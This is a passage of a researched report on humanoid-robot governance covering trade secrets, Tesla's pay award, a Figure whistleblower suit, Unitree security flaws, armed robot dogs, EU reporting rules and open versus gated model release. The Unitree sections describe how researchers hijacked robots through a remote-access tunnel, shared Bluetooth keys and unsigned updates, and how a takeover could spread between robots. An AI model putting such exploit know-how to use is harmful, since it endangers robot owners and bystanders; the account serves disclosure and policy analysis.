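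Trade secret theft will probably get harder to prove as more of a robot's ability comes from a trained model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* shows how outsiders can detect a theft with the example of a software company that copied another's code, including its bugs. Trained models rarely show such clear signs of copying. If an engineer took a year of recorded hand movements and trained a new model on them, the new robot might grip a cup much as the old one did, but so might a robot trained on honestly collected data.

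Trade secret law therefore works best as a deterrent, because a lawsuit is expensive for a young company even if it wins. It is slow as a security control. Tesla sued nine months after Li left and got its answer five months later. It is also a weak defence against foreign copying, because the federal law covers conduct abroad only when the offender is American or when someone took a step towards the offence in the United States.

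### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call of October 22, 2025, Musk asked what would happen if he built an "enormous robot army" and shareholders then removed him. He said he would not feel comfortable building it without "a strong influence" over it. He said he should have enough votes to be influential, but not so many that he could not be fired if he went insane. He had made a similar demand in January 2024, for about 25 percent of the votes.

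Two weeks after the call, on November 6, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could take him there, with more than 75 percent of votes in favour. Musk then held around 15 percent of the votes. The award offers him up to about 424 million more shares, roughly 12 percent of the company, in twelve instalments. To earn each one, he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one of twelve operating targets. He can vote the shares once he earns them, years before he can sell them.

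One of the operating targets is the delivery of a million robots, about 18 times all the humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. However, the award counts almost any mobile machine that Tesla makes and that uses AI, humanoid or not, apart from its vehicles, so a simple delivery cart might qualify. Musk could also miss the robot target and still earn eleven of the twelve instalments, so the award could increase his voting power at Tesla even if the company never delivered the robots. The increase also does not depend on the robots being safe.

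Voting power matters for access because a maker can keep some control of its robots through their software, as with Spot. Whoever directs Tesla can decide what an update allows a million machines to do. Musk's worry that the wrong person could end up in charge of them is reasonable, but his solution protects only against other people, not against his own misuse of the robots.

Supporters had good reasons to vote yes. The award pays nothing unless Tesla grows enormously, and Tesla's board argued that Musk might leave without it. A founder with a large stake can also keep a slow, costly project going when other investors want quick profits. Twenty-five percent is also much less than the majority of votes that Mark Zuckerberg holds at Meta. Opponents included Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which objected to the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on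 Musk.

### Who could still overrule him

Tesla's board can dismiss Musk at any time, however many shares he holds, but it might be reluctant to. Its members include his brother, and it had just argued that losing him would badly damage the company. But the award's last two instalments depend on a plan for choosing his successor, which gives the directors some leverage late in the process.

Shareholders can replace the directors, but this would be harder if Musk held 25 percent of the shares. If everyone voted, his opponents would need two-thirds of the other shares to reach a majority, and almost 90 percent of them on any question that requires two-thirds of all shares. Real turnout is lower, so he would come close to a veto on such questions.

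Courts used to be the strongest check on Musk's control of Tesla. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his 2018 pay award after a suit by a shareholder who had owned nine shares. The judge found that Musk had controlled the deal while holding about 22 percent of the company, less than the new award could bring him. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas. In May 2025 it used a new Texas law to require that anyone suing the directors on the company's behalf hold at least 3 percent of the shares, worth about $45 billion at the time of the November vote. Only a few very large investment firms own that much. Delaware's supreme court restored the 2018 award in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it had been too drastic a remedy.

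Investors of any size can still sue over misleading statements, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, can act on them. But these cases concern what Tesla tells investors, and a company could pursue a dangerous plan while describing it accurately.

Safety regulators have narrower powers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can penalise an employer whose robots endanger workers, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous household robot. Neither agency approves humanoids before sale or has authority over who commands a fleet of them. For now, the small size of the fleet is a more effective limit. According to The Next Web, Tesla had deployed only a little over 1,000 of its latest Optimus robots by mid-2026, all in its own facilities, and their hands were still the weakest part.

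### Figure's former head of product safety

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He says he warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door.

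Gruendel's complaint alleges that he prepared a safety plan that Figure showed to prospective investors, then gutted once they had invested. That round valued Figure at $39 billion. Gruendel says Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most thorough written complaints, and cited a change in business direction. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

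Both accounts date from the filing of the suit, and neither is proof. Gruendel has a financial interest in his version. A robot strong enough to lift boxes will always be able to injure someone, so its strength matters less than how fast it moves near people and how reliably it stops. Figure holds the test results on both.

The case matters for outside control because the public learned of the dispute from a lawsuit by an employee who had lost his job, not from a published inspection of Figure's robots. If he had resigned quietly, or if Figure had paid him for his silence, the gash in the refrigerator door would probably have stayed private.

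### What secrecy keeps from outsiders

The "reasonable measures" that help a company win a trade secret case also keep safety information inside the company. Tesla's nondisclosure agreement covers all information, in any form, that employees gain through their work, so it applies to a list of laboratory injuries as well as a motor design. Few companies draft such agreements to hide dangers, but an engineer who reads one may well decide to say nothing about them.

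Under the U.S. Code, a person is immune from trade secret liability for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same applies to including the secret in a court document filed under seal, which the public can't read. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, a customer or a rival's safety team. It also requires a suspected violation, and in a new industry much dangerous conduct may break no specific rule.

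Private dispute resolution also limits public information about such cases. Li had agreed to arbitrate contract and trade secret disputes with Tesla, and arbitration is usually private. Tesla therefore sought only an injunction against him in court and directed its claims for damages at Proception. Even the court case left no findings for other companies or regulators to learn from, because it settled.

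Governments can still require disclosure. When California ordered AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, xAI sued, arguing that the law would expose its trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the suit because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary and concerned high-level summaries, so a demand for detailed robot test data would be harder to defend.

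Car regulation shows what a reporting duty for robots could look like. Federal regulators require carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, so Tesla must report on its cars but has no equivalent duty for Optimus. Employers must tell the workplace safety agency within hours if a robot kills or hospitalizes a worker. A robot that slashes a refrigerator with nobody in its way triggers no such report, although the incident may be the best warning of a later injury.

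### Do the frontier-AI laws reach a robot maker?

Two recent state laws might seem to fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects certain employees who warn of danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours but has no comparable section on whistleblowers.

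SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's law has similar thresholds.

Figure almost certainly falls below the computing threshold. It said the largest part of its first Helix model, announced in February 2025, had seven billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, a generous amount, would therefore take about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/160 of the threshold. Later models may be larger, but they would have to be much larger to reach it.

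Tesla easily passes the revenue test. The computing test is harder to judge from outside because Tesla discloses little about how much computing its training runs use. A model that only drives cars or moves robot limbs may also not count as general-purpose. If Optimus ran on Grok, xAI's language model, the duties would most naturally fall on xAI, which trained it. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning together with the original training, so a robot maker that heavily adapted another developer's giant model might be covered, though that reading is untested.

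Even for a robot maker above the threshold, SB 53's requirements would be narrow. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, mainly when they warn of a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A warning that a robot could fracture someone's skull would fall far short of that definition. The duty to report incidents is slightly broader because it includes any loss of control over a covered model that injures someone.

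Gruendel's protection therefore comes from ordinary California employment law, which bars employers from punishing staff who report hazards or suspected violations, even if only to their managers. The law covers robot makers of every size, however they trained their software. But it works through lawsuits by people who have already lost their jobs, and it gives the state no robot test data unless somebody complains.

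## Unitree: weak security in widely sold robots

Outsiders know much more about the flaws in Unitree's robots than in Tesla's or Figure's, because anyone with a few thousand dollars can buy a Unitree robot and take it apart. Its Go1 quadruped cost $2,500 to $8,500, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. Unitree sold more than 33,000 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025 and earned over 40 percent of its revenue abroad, according to the draft prospectus it published in May 2026 for a Shanghai stock listing.

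Since March 2025, security researchers have published a series of serious flaws in Unitree's robots. Discussion of the flaws tends to mix up three risks: a stranger could hijack a robot, Unitree could control or collect data from robots it has already sold, or an owner could use a robot to hurt or spy on people. Better security protects against hijackers, but not against Unitree, which writes the security software, or an owner who means harm.

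### The Go1's remote-access service

In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access program on its Go1 robot without telling buyers. The program started whenever the robot did and, if the robot was online, could connect it to an outside user through CloudSail, a Chinese commercial service. Unitree, or anyone with the right key, could then take full control of the robot and try to reach other computers on the owner's network, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers that catalogues software flaws.

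Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who came across the service's web interface could, without logging in, see where Go1s were and watch live video from those online. They could also easily take full control of a robot if its owner had not changed the default password. Makris and Finisterre tested the flaw on each other's robots, and also found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed at some point.

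Unitree called this a vulnerability, not a backdoor, in a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. It said hackers had illegally obtained a key belonging to the company that ran the tunnel service. It also said that the service existed to demonstrate remote control, that any user who logged in to the robot could see the files, and that a Go1 stayed offline unless its owner connected it. Unitree changed the key on March 24 and ended the exposure by shutting the service down on March 29. It acted within days of the public disclosure, but the researchers had raised their suspicions with the company on Twitter in December 2023.

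The Go1 findings show that Unitree could access its customers' robots, though nobody has shown that it did. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the flaw "intentional", but Makris told Axios he could not tell whether it was deliberate or just "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Unitree's point about the visible files is weak, since few robot dog buyers inspect the internal computer. Still, a company that wanted to spy would probably have hidden its tools better. The intention made little practical difference to owners, because the service gave access to strangers as well as Unitree.

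### A flaw that can spread from robot to robot

Unitree said on April 1, 2025, that its newer models used a more secure system. That September, Makris and Finisterre showed that a stranger could take over those models as well.

The newer robots use Bluetooth to let owners set up Wi-Fi from a phone. Unitree had built the same encryption keys into every robot, and the set-up software did not properly check what it received. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a Go2 or B2 quadruped or a G1 or H1 humanoid. A hijacked robot could attack other Unitree robots nearby, which could attack more in turn. The researchers published a demonstration that only restarted the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the exploit as the first major public one for a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Police in Nottinghamshire,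 England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), and then it stopped replying. The researchers went public on September 20. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, but AHA! confirmed on October 7 that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability. Almost a year after that, independent researchers still had not documented a public patch, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

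In February 2026 Makris published another weakness, in Unitree's software updates. The robots cannot distinguish a genuine update from an altered one, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Unlike the owner of a Spot, a Unitree owner can replace the whole operating system, and so can an intruder with access to the robot. AHA! knew of no public method for installing an altered update without the owner noticing, which makes this flaw less urgent than the Bluetooth one. Nobody told Unitree before publication, because of what AHA! called the company's past hostility to such reports.

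Unitree's relations with researchers had improved by the summer. Olivier Laflamme, another researcher, spent about three months on the G1 and found new ways to take it over. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes the worst, which involved Unitree's servers. They held the keys to every G1 and would release a robot's key to any customer with a free account, without checking that the customer owned that robot. Unitree fixed this within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and cooperated so well that he called the process close to ideal.

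When the flaws in the robot's own software were disclosed in late August, The Hacker News could not verify that any released version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree has made repairs quickly when it could make them on a server, as with the Go1's tunnel and the G1's keys, and slowly when it had to change software on customers' robots. Server repairs are easier, but the Bluetooth flaw has been public for more than a year.

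Lack of money does not explain the delay. According to its prospectus, Unitree made an adjusted profit of about 590 million yuan in 2025, four times its research and development spending, with a gross margin of 60 percent. The risk factors in the prospectus include exchange rates, outsourced labour and leaks of the company's own technology, but not weak security in the robots. Outside shareholders could not easily insist on better security because the founder, Wang Xingxing, controlled about 69 percent of the votes before the listing.

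Hijacking is the best supported of the three risks, since several researchers have hijacked robots they had in front of them. Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. There is still no public evidence that criminals or spies have hijacked one. Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* found only security researchers using the August flaws. An attack that spreads across many robots also remains a prediction, because Laflamme tested his method on only two G1s in the same room.

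### What the G1 sends to Unitree

The main evidence that Unitree collects data from robots it has sold comes from Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and so has an interest in alarming results. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), he took a G1 apart, studied its software and recorded the data it sent out during ten minutes on September 9, 2025.

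Within seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two outside servers. Every five minutes it sent a report on its battery, its orientation, the position and temperature of its joints, the programs it was running and the load on its processor. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. If he stopped the programs that sent the reports, the robot restarted them.

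These reports would show Unitree when a customer uses the robot and roughly how it moves, but they contain no pictures or sound. The audit's summary nevertheless lists audio and visual data among the data the G1 transmits. The robot has microphones, a depth camera and software that can stream video to the cloud. But in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) acknowledged that their limited inspection had not confirmed that these channels were used for surveillance.

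The audit's figures suggest that the robot sent no recording by this route in those ten minutes. It sent about 215 kilobytes to the two servers. Ten minutes of speech takes about 600 kilobytes at 8 kilobits per second, a common rate for compressed phone calls, and video takes far more. The audit also gives a transmission rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, but this is probably a momentary speed, because ten minutes at that rate would total about 77 megabytes.

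The recording does not settle the matter, though. The G1's chatbot uses a separate connection that may well carry users' speech, and Unitree can change what the robot sends by updating its software. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the robot regularly sends technical data without its owners' agreement, while covert listening or filming is an inference from what the hardware could do.

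Unitree responded on September 29, 2025, in a statement reported at length in Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). The company said its robots do not go online unless the customer sets them up to, and that a connected robot may send "basic" information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. It also said it collects no private or sensitive data without permission. Joint positions arguably count as health status, though few customers would guess that from the term.

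Unitree also disputes Mayoral-Vilches's claim that the data goes to servers in China. The settings he extracted from the robot list one address for China and a different default address, which is consistent with Unitree's account but doesn't prove it. The location matters less than either side implies, because Unitree controls the servers wherever they are, and the Chinese government could press a Chinese company for data it keeps abroad.

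Alias Robotics later checked Unitree's updates and found minor fixes, but the regular reports continued, according to its article *Insecure Humanoids*. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a review by CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, treats the risk as real but notes that nobody has yet repeated the findings at scale across different software versions. It advises owners to put the robot on an isolated network and block any traffic they have not approved.

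Keeping the robot offline is simpler. *How secure are robots?*, from the Swiss university ZHAW, says the university does this with its G1 and leaves Bluetooth unused. This works for a laboratory whose staff can program the robot through a second computer. A household or shop would lose the phone app and any security updates that might later protect the robot from hijackers.

### Rifles on robot dogs

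An owner can misuse a robot without exploiting a security flaw, and Unitree's machines have already carried weapons. In 2024 Chinese state television showed the company's B1 quadrupeds with assault rifles on their backs in a joint exercise between the Chinese and Cambodian armies. In July 2025 a military training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing used Unitree machines with rifles and rocket launchers, according to ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies Into Military Suppliers*.

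Unitree signed the 2022 open letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots. In August 2025 it said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. That may well be true, since Unitree sells online and through distributors, and buyers can mount a rifle on a quadruped without the maker's help.

But the signatories also promised to review how customers intended to use their robots, when possible. An army exercising with a company's robots on national television is easy to notice, yet Unitree's statement, at least as ThreatBeat reports it, names no buyer or distributor that the company stopped supplying. The footage proves that soldiers armed Unitree robots, but whether Unitree knew of the plans or helped is still a matter of inference.

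The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) went further in a letter of May 6, 2025, to the secretaries of defence and commerce and the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, arguing that Unitree bridges civilian and military technology. Among other points, it cited Wang's attendance at a closed-door meeting with Xi Jinping that February. His attendance is some evidence of the company's standing with the government, but little evidence about robots armed with rifles.

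AHA! notes that police and armed forces in the United States and Europe, not just Chinese forces, use Unitree robots in dangerous situations. Washington worries that Chinese soldiers can use an armed B1 as they intend, while an American bomb squad should worry that it might lose control of its own Go2.

### The Pentagon's list

On June 8, 2026, the US defence department added Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies", along with Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The list now names 188 firms. The department had published a version in February and withdrawn it without explanation, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*.

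The department compiles the list under Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021. To list a firm, it must decide that the firm qualifies as a Chinese military company, provides commercial services or manufactures, produces or exports goods, and operates directly or indirectly in the United States. The stated aim is to counter China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the Chinese army acquires technology from companies and universities that appear to be civilian, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. A firm can be listed without ever having sold a weapon, so Unitree's listing does not show that it armed its robots.

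The listing has a narrow legal effect. Section 1260H only requires the department to publish the names, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Starting June 30, 2026, a later law bars the department from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies, and the ban extends to indirect purchases a year later. The listing does not stop an American university or police force from buying a Unitree robot with its own money, although a separate US market ban in July covered new foreign-made models.

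Further restrictions could follow. The president must tell Congress every two years whether any listed firm also belongs on a Treasury list that restricts American investment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). This could matter to Unitree, which has just turned to the stock market. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called the listing "a warning signal, not a solution" and urged the Commerce Department to investigate Unitree for its Entity List. Being placed on that list would hurt more, since American suppliers would need a licence to sell to Unitree, which says imports make up about a fifth of the materials it buys. China's commerce ministry demanded that the United States reverse the listings and threatened countermeasures, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Rebukes US Over ‘Military’ Labeling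 of Its Top Firms* (2026).

Unitree's listing as a military company deters some buyers but does little about the security flaws, because the company cannot get off the list by fixing its Bluetooth security.

### New duties to report and repair

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that, until recently, companies mostly chose what to disclose about flaws in their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act changed this for almost anything that connects to a network, including robots. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents in products sold in the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website where companies file these reports. According to its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also covers some organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that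 they help develop such products.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. National response teams receive the reports and normally share them with their counterparts in other EU countries. They can delay sharing them on security grounds in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission.

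The EU's new reporting rule for "actively exploited" flaws doesn't cover most of what researchers have found in Unitree's robots. Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme broke into the machines to expose their flaws, and the rule doesn't require a company to report a flaw found this way until someone uses it maliciously. Unitree could therefore have kept quiet about the Bluetooth flaw. The Go1 case might have been different, because Unitree said in its defence that hackers had used a stolen key to control customers' robots and watch their video. A company that said this today about a product on the EU market would probably have to report it within 24 hours.

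The duty to repair flaws starts later, in December 2027. From then, new products will have to meet security requirements before they go on sale in the EU, and manufacturers will have to handle flaws throughout a product's working life, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* from Ireland's NCSC. A robot that shares its encryption keys with every other robot of its type would have trouble passing. The requirements generally do not apply to machines sold before that date, so the Go2s and G1s already in Europe may never get the protection.

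Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, and to fix them promptly. Unitree's slow handling of the Bluetooth flaw suggests that the duty to fix is hard to enforce. The rule also lets the Chinese government learn of a flaw in a robot before the robot's foreign owners do.

Some robot makers now invite researchers to report security flaws. Boston Dynamics has a page for such reports and promises a timely response. Unitree's rival AgiBot published its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) on September 4, a week before the EU's reporting duty began. The EU law probably influenced the timing, though AgiBot does not mention it. Such a policy gives researchers an address to write to, which could have helped Makris and Finisterre in 2023, but it does not oblige the company to fix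 anything by a particular date.

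## Open and gated release of robot software and models

Security researchers had to break into Unitree's robots to get at their software, but developers publish much other robot software for anyone to download, study and change. In a gated release, the developer instead decides who gets a program or trained model, and on what terms.

### How openness helps the wrong people

Righetti and Boulanin argue that free papers, code and hardware designs make it easier for everyone to build robots, including armies and armed groups. One of their examples is ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is free software for routine jobs such as passing data between a robot's sensors and its motors. Its developers meant it for civilian robots, but a military offshoot, ROS-M, now supports the development of robots for armed forces. Ukrainian manufacturers have similarly put Betaflight, free flight-control software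 written for civilian drones, into kamikaze drones. Outside robotics, the American and Chinese militaries have both reportedly used Llama, a language model that Meta lets people download.

These cases show that armies use open software, but not how much they depend on it. The US military, for example, could pay for its own version of ROS. Righetti and Boulanin treat cheap commercial drones as the main reason Ukrainian soldiers could improvise so much, and open software and 3D printing as a further help. Open software probably matters most to a group with little money and few engineers, such as the Islamic State, which would struggle to write flight software from scratch.

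The biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen new papers for material that could help someone cause an outbreak, but the servers that roboticists use have no comparable check. Righetti and Boulanin find this difference odd, because few groups can produce a nuclear or biological weapon, while a motivated individual can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts.

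Attackers can also target open software. Unknown people tried to insert a backdoor into XZ Utils, a free compression tool distributed with Linux, and someone could corrupt a public collection of robot training data in the same way. Most ROS users admit that they spend too little effort on security. Even so, Righetti and Boulanin think it would be very damaging for roboticists to stop publishing, and want them to assess each release first.

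### Scoring a release

The likelihood of misuse depends partly on the work itself and partly on how the developer releases it, because both affect what someone would need to get the work, adapt it and do harm with it. A tested software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, and research on swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgery. A documented public repository reaches more people than a paper behind a paywall, and even an expert may be unable to use code without documentation.

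To judge severity, a developer asks who or what the misuse would affect, how widely and how often, and whether the harm would follow directly or through later events. Righetti and Boulanin suggest scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplying the two scores.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
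| Medium likelihood (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The developer can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or the government.

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish a tested package, with a manual, that lets twenty cheap drones fly as a swarm. An attacker could use it almost unchanged and could hurt many people, so it scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity. Multiplied together, these give 9, a score that warrants drastic measures. A purely theoretical paper on the same subject might score 1 for likelihood, which would reduce the result to 3.

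An open design for a surgical robot also scores 1 for likelihood, but its severity depends on how the laboratory measures harm. If the laboratory counts how many people a misuser could hurt at once, the answer is one, and the design's overall score is 1. If it considers how badly that person could be hurt, the severity is 3, and the design gets the same overall score as the swarm paper. The matrix has no rule for choosing between these measures.

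A total of 3 is also ambiguous. The grid labels it medium risk, but Righetti and Boulanin's key puts scores from 1 to 3 in the low band, which may need no action. The key also lists 6 under both medium and high. A laboratory keen to publish could choose whichever rating it preferred.

The chip company Nvidia publishes a model for surgical robots, adapted with 601 hours of recordings from seven kinds of robot. In Nvidia's *GR00T-H-N1.7*, the page that accompanies the download, the company calls the model "ready for commercial use" but says that it is not for patient care. An earlier version, Nvidia's *GR00T-H*, was for research and development only. An overconfident clinic is more likely to misuse the model than an assassin is. Medical regulators would stop most hospitals from trying it, so the likelihood is perhaps 1, or 2 in a country with weak regulators, and the total is 3 or 6.

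The matrix also leaves out what others have already published. A fifth free swarming package adds much less danger than the first, but both would get the same score. Righetti and Boulanin do want developers to weigh the benefits of a release and to consult a range of people, since a company, an academic and a likely victim will judge it differently. The scores are still worth writing down because developers then have to give reasons that others can dispute.

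### A roadmap without an enforcer

Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap has four parts. Universities would teach dual-use risk and cybersecurity within core robotics courses. Funders, journals and conferences would ask for risk assessments and reward good ones. The robotics community would moderate the spread of high-risk material and agree on red lines for uses that nobody should support.

Moderation is the most demanding of these. Conferences and preprint servers could screen papers, and online repositories could ask people to prove who they are and say what they want the code for, as gene synthesis companies already do. Professional bodies could sort robotics work into risk levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Righetti and Boulanin concede that a company or government could use such rules as a pretext for closing off research.

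Terms of use would enforce their red lines by letting a developer withdraw access, refuse updates, or sue or blacklist a user, much as Boston Dynamics' contracts do. Reaching agreement would be slow, as states have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and are still divided over what to prohibit.

Righetti and Boulanin's plan is entirely voluntary, and they present it as a change of culture rather than a call for regulation. It is therefore easy to start and can cross borders. But it will mostly influence people who were already willing to be careful, and a repository's identity check does little if someone has put the same code on another site.

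### What a developer can take back

A developer with doubts about a release has several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. These options differ most in what the developer can still do after something goes wrong.

| Option | How it works | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed publication | Leave out the details most useful for harm | Publish them later | Readers working out the missing details |
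| Staged release | Release parts over time and watch for misuse | Delay or cancel the next stage | Stages already released |
| Identity checks | Admit only known users who accept terms | Refuse new users and stop sending updates | Copies that approved users keep or pass on |
| Reduced version | Remove some abilities | Hold back the full version | Users rebuilding what is missing |
| Technical locks | Limit where the software works, monitor it or resist tampering | Block misuse while the lock holds | Copies whose lock someone has broken |
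| Restrictive licence | Forbid certain uses | End the user's rights and sue | Use by people who ignore the terms |

OpenAI released its language models in stages from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Researchers who used AI to look for new drugs withheld details that might have helped someone design poisons.

The most important difference between forms of release is whether the model's weights leave the developer's computers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, a robot sends in camera images and receives movement commands in return. The developer keeps the weights, sees much of what customers do and can cut any of them off. Once customers have the weights on their own machines, the developer has to rely on technical locks, lawsuits and the customers' good faith.

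Publication is also irreversible, because a company cannot recall the copies. If it withholds a model, it can still publish it later. Even governments have little control over published copies. Export licensing, which China has just imposed on its most advanced humanoids, comes too late for a file that people abroad have already downloaded.

Every access check still turns away some honest users, and students and small laboratories are the most likely to give up.

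### Who releases what

The choice between open and gated release now matters most for robot foundation models, and the leading developers have chosen differently. The table shows their choices as of late 2026.

| Model | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Google DeepMind) | Partners only, on cloud servers | No public price or release date |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google DeepMind) | Selected testers | Runs on the robot itself |
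| π0 and π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | Published weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Physical Intelligence's latest models | Hosted service with a waitlist | Company keeps the weights |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | Published weights | Nvidia's own licence |
| GR00T 2 (Nvidia) | Weights promised for December 2026 | None announced by mid-November |
| Praxis-1 (Runway) | Published weights | Apache 2.0 |

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, restricts access most tightly. Its robots use a reasoning model to plan a task and an action model to turn the plan into movements. Google opened the reasoning model to all developers in September 2025, according to its *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. When the second generation came out in July 2026, the reasoning model was again public, but only early partners received the action models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics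 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reported that the company was by then working with more than 100 selected testers. Others could join a waitlist through Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest action model on November 10. The public has no access to it, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Partners with access include Boston Dynamics and the humanoid maker Apptronik, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports.

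When Google DeepMind released its first model that runs on the robot itself in 2025, it said it was starting with trusted testers to learn how people used the model and how safe it was. That is a sensible use of staged release, but the later stages have been slow to arrive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* page still lists the successor as available only to trusted testers. The caution makes some sense for this model, which works without a network connection and adapts to a new robot with fewer than 200 examples, so Google would have trouble cutting off a tester who misused it.

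Google's public reasoning model can pass its plans to any action model, including one from another company. If Google denies someone access to its own action model, they could still connect the reasoning model to weights that a rival has published. Google's remaining control is that it hosts the reasoning model and could close that person's account.

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, has moved from open towards gated release. It published the code and weights of its first model, π0, so that anyone could try adapting it to their own robots. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that allows almost any use, including military use, and that the owner cannot revoke. LLM Reference's *π0.5* gives the same terms for π0's successor.

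Physical Intelligence's latest models are available only as a hosted service, which the company announced on October 13 in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload recordings, adapt a model on the company's servers and receive movement commands for their robots over the internet. Hosting works as a security measure because the company can now refuse a customer or stop serving one, although it presents the service only as a convenience and a way to learn from customers. The service depends on an internet connection, which gave some early users trouble. One customer runs an unmanned wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah, and a machine like that needs a safe way to stop if the service drops out.

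Nvidia publishes the most, and its terms have become looser. In April, Nvidia (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoids, under a licence that allows commercial work such as packaging and inspection. The choice of licence was not obvious, because the code page listed Apache 2.0 while the page for the weights listed Nvidia's own licence, as the user hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0 ?*.

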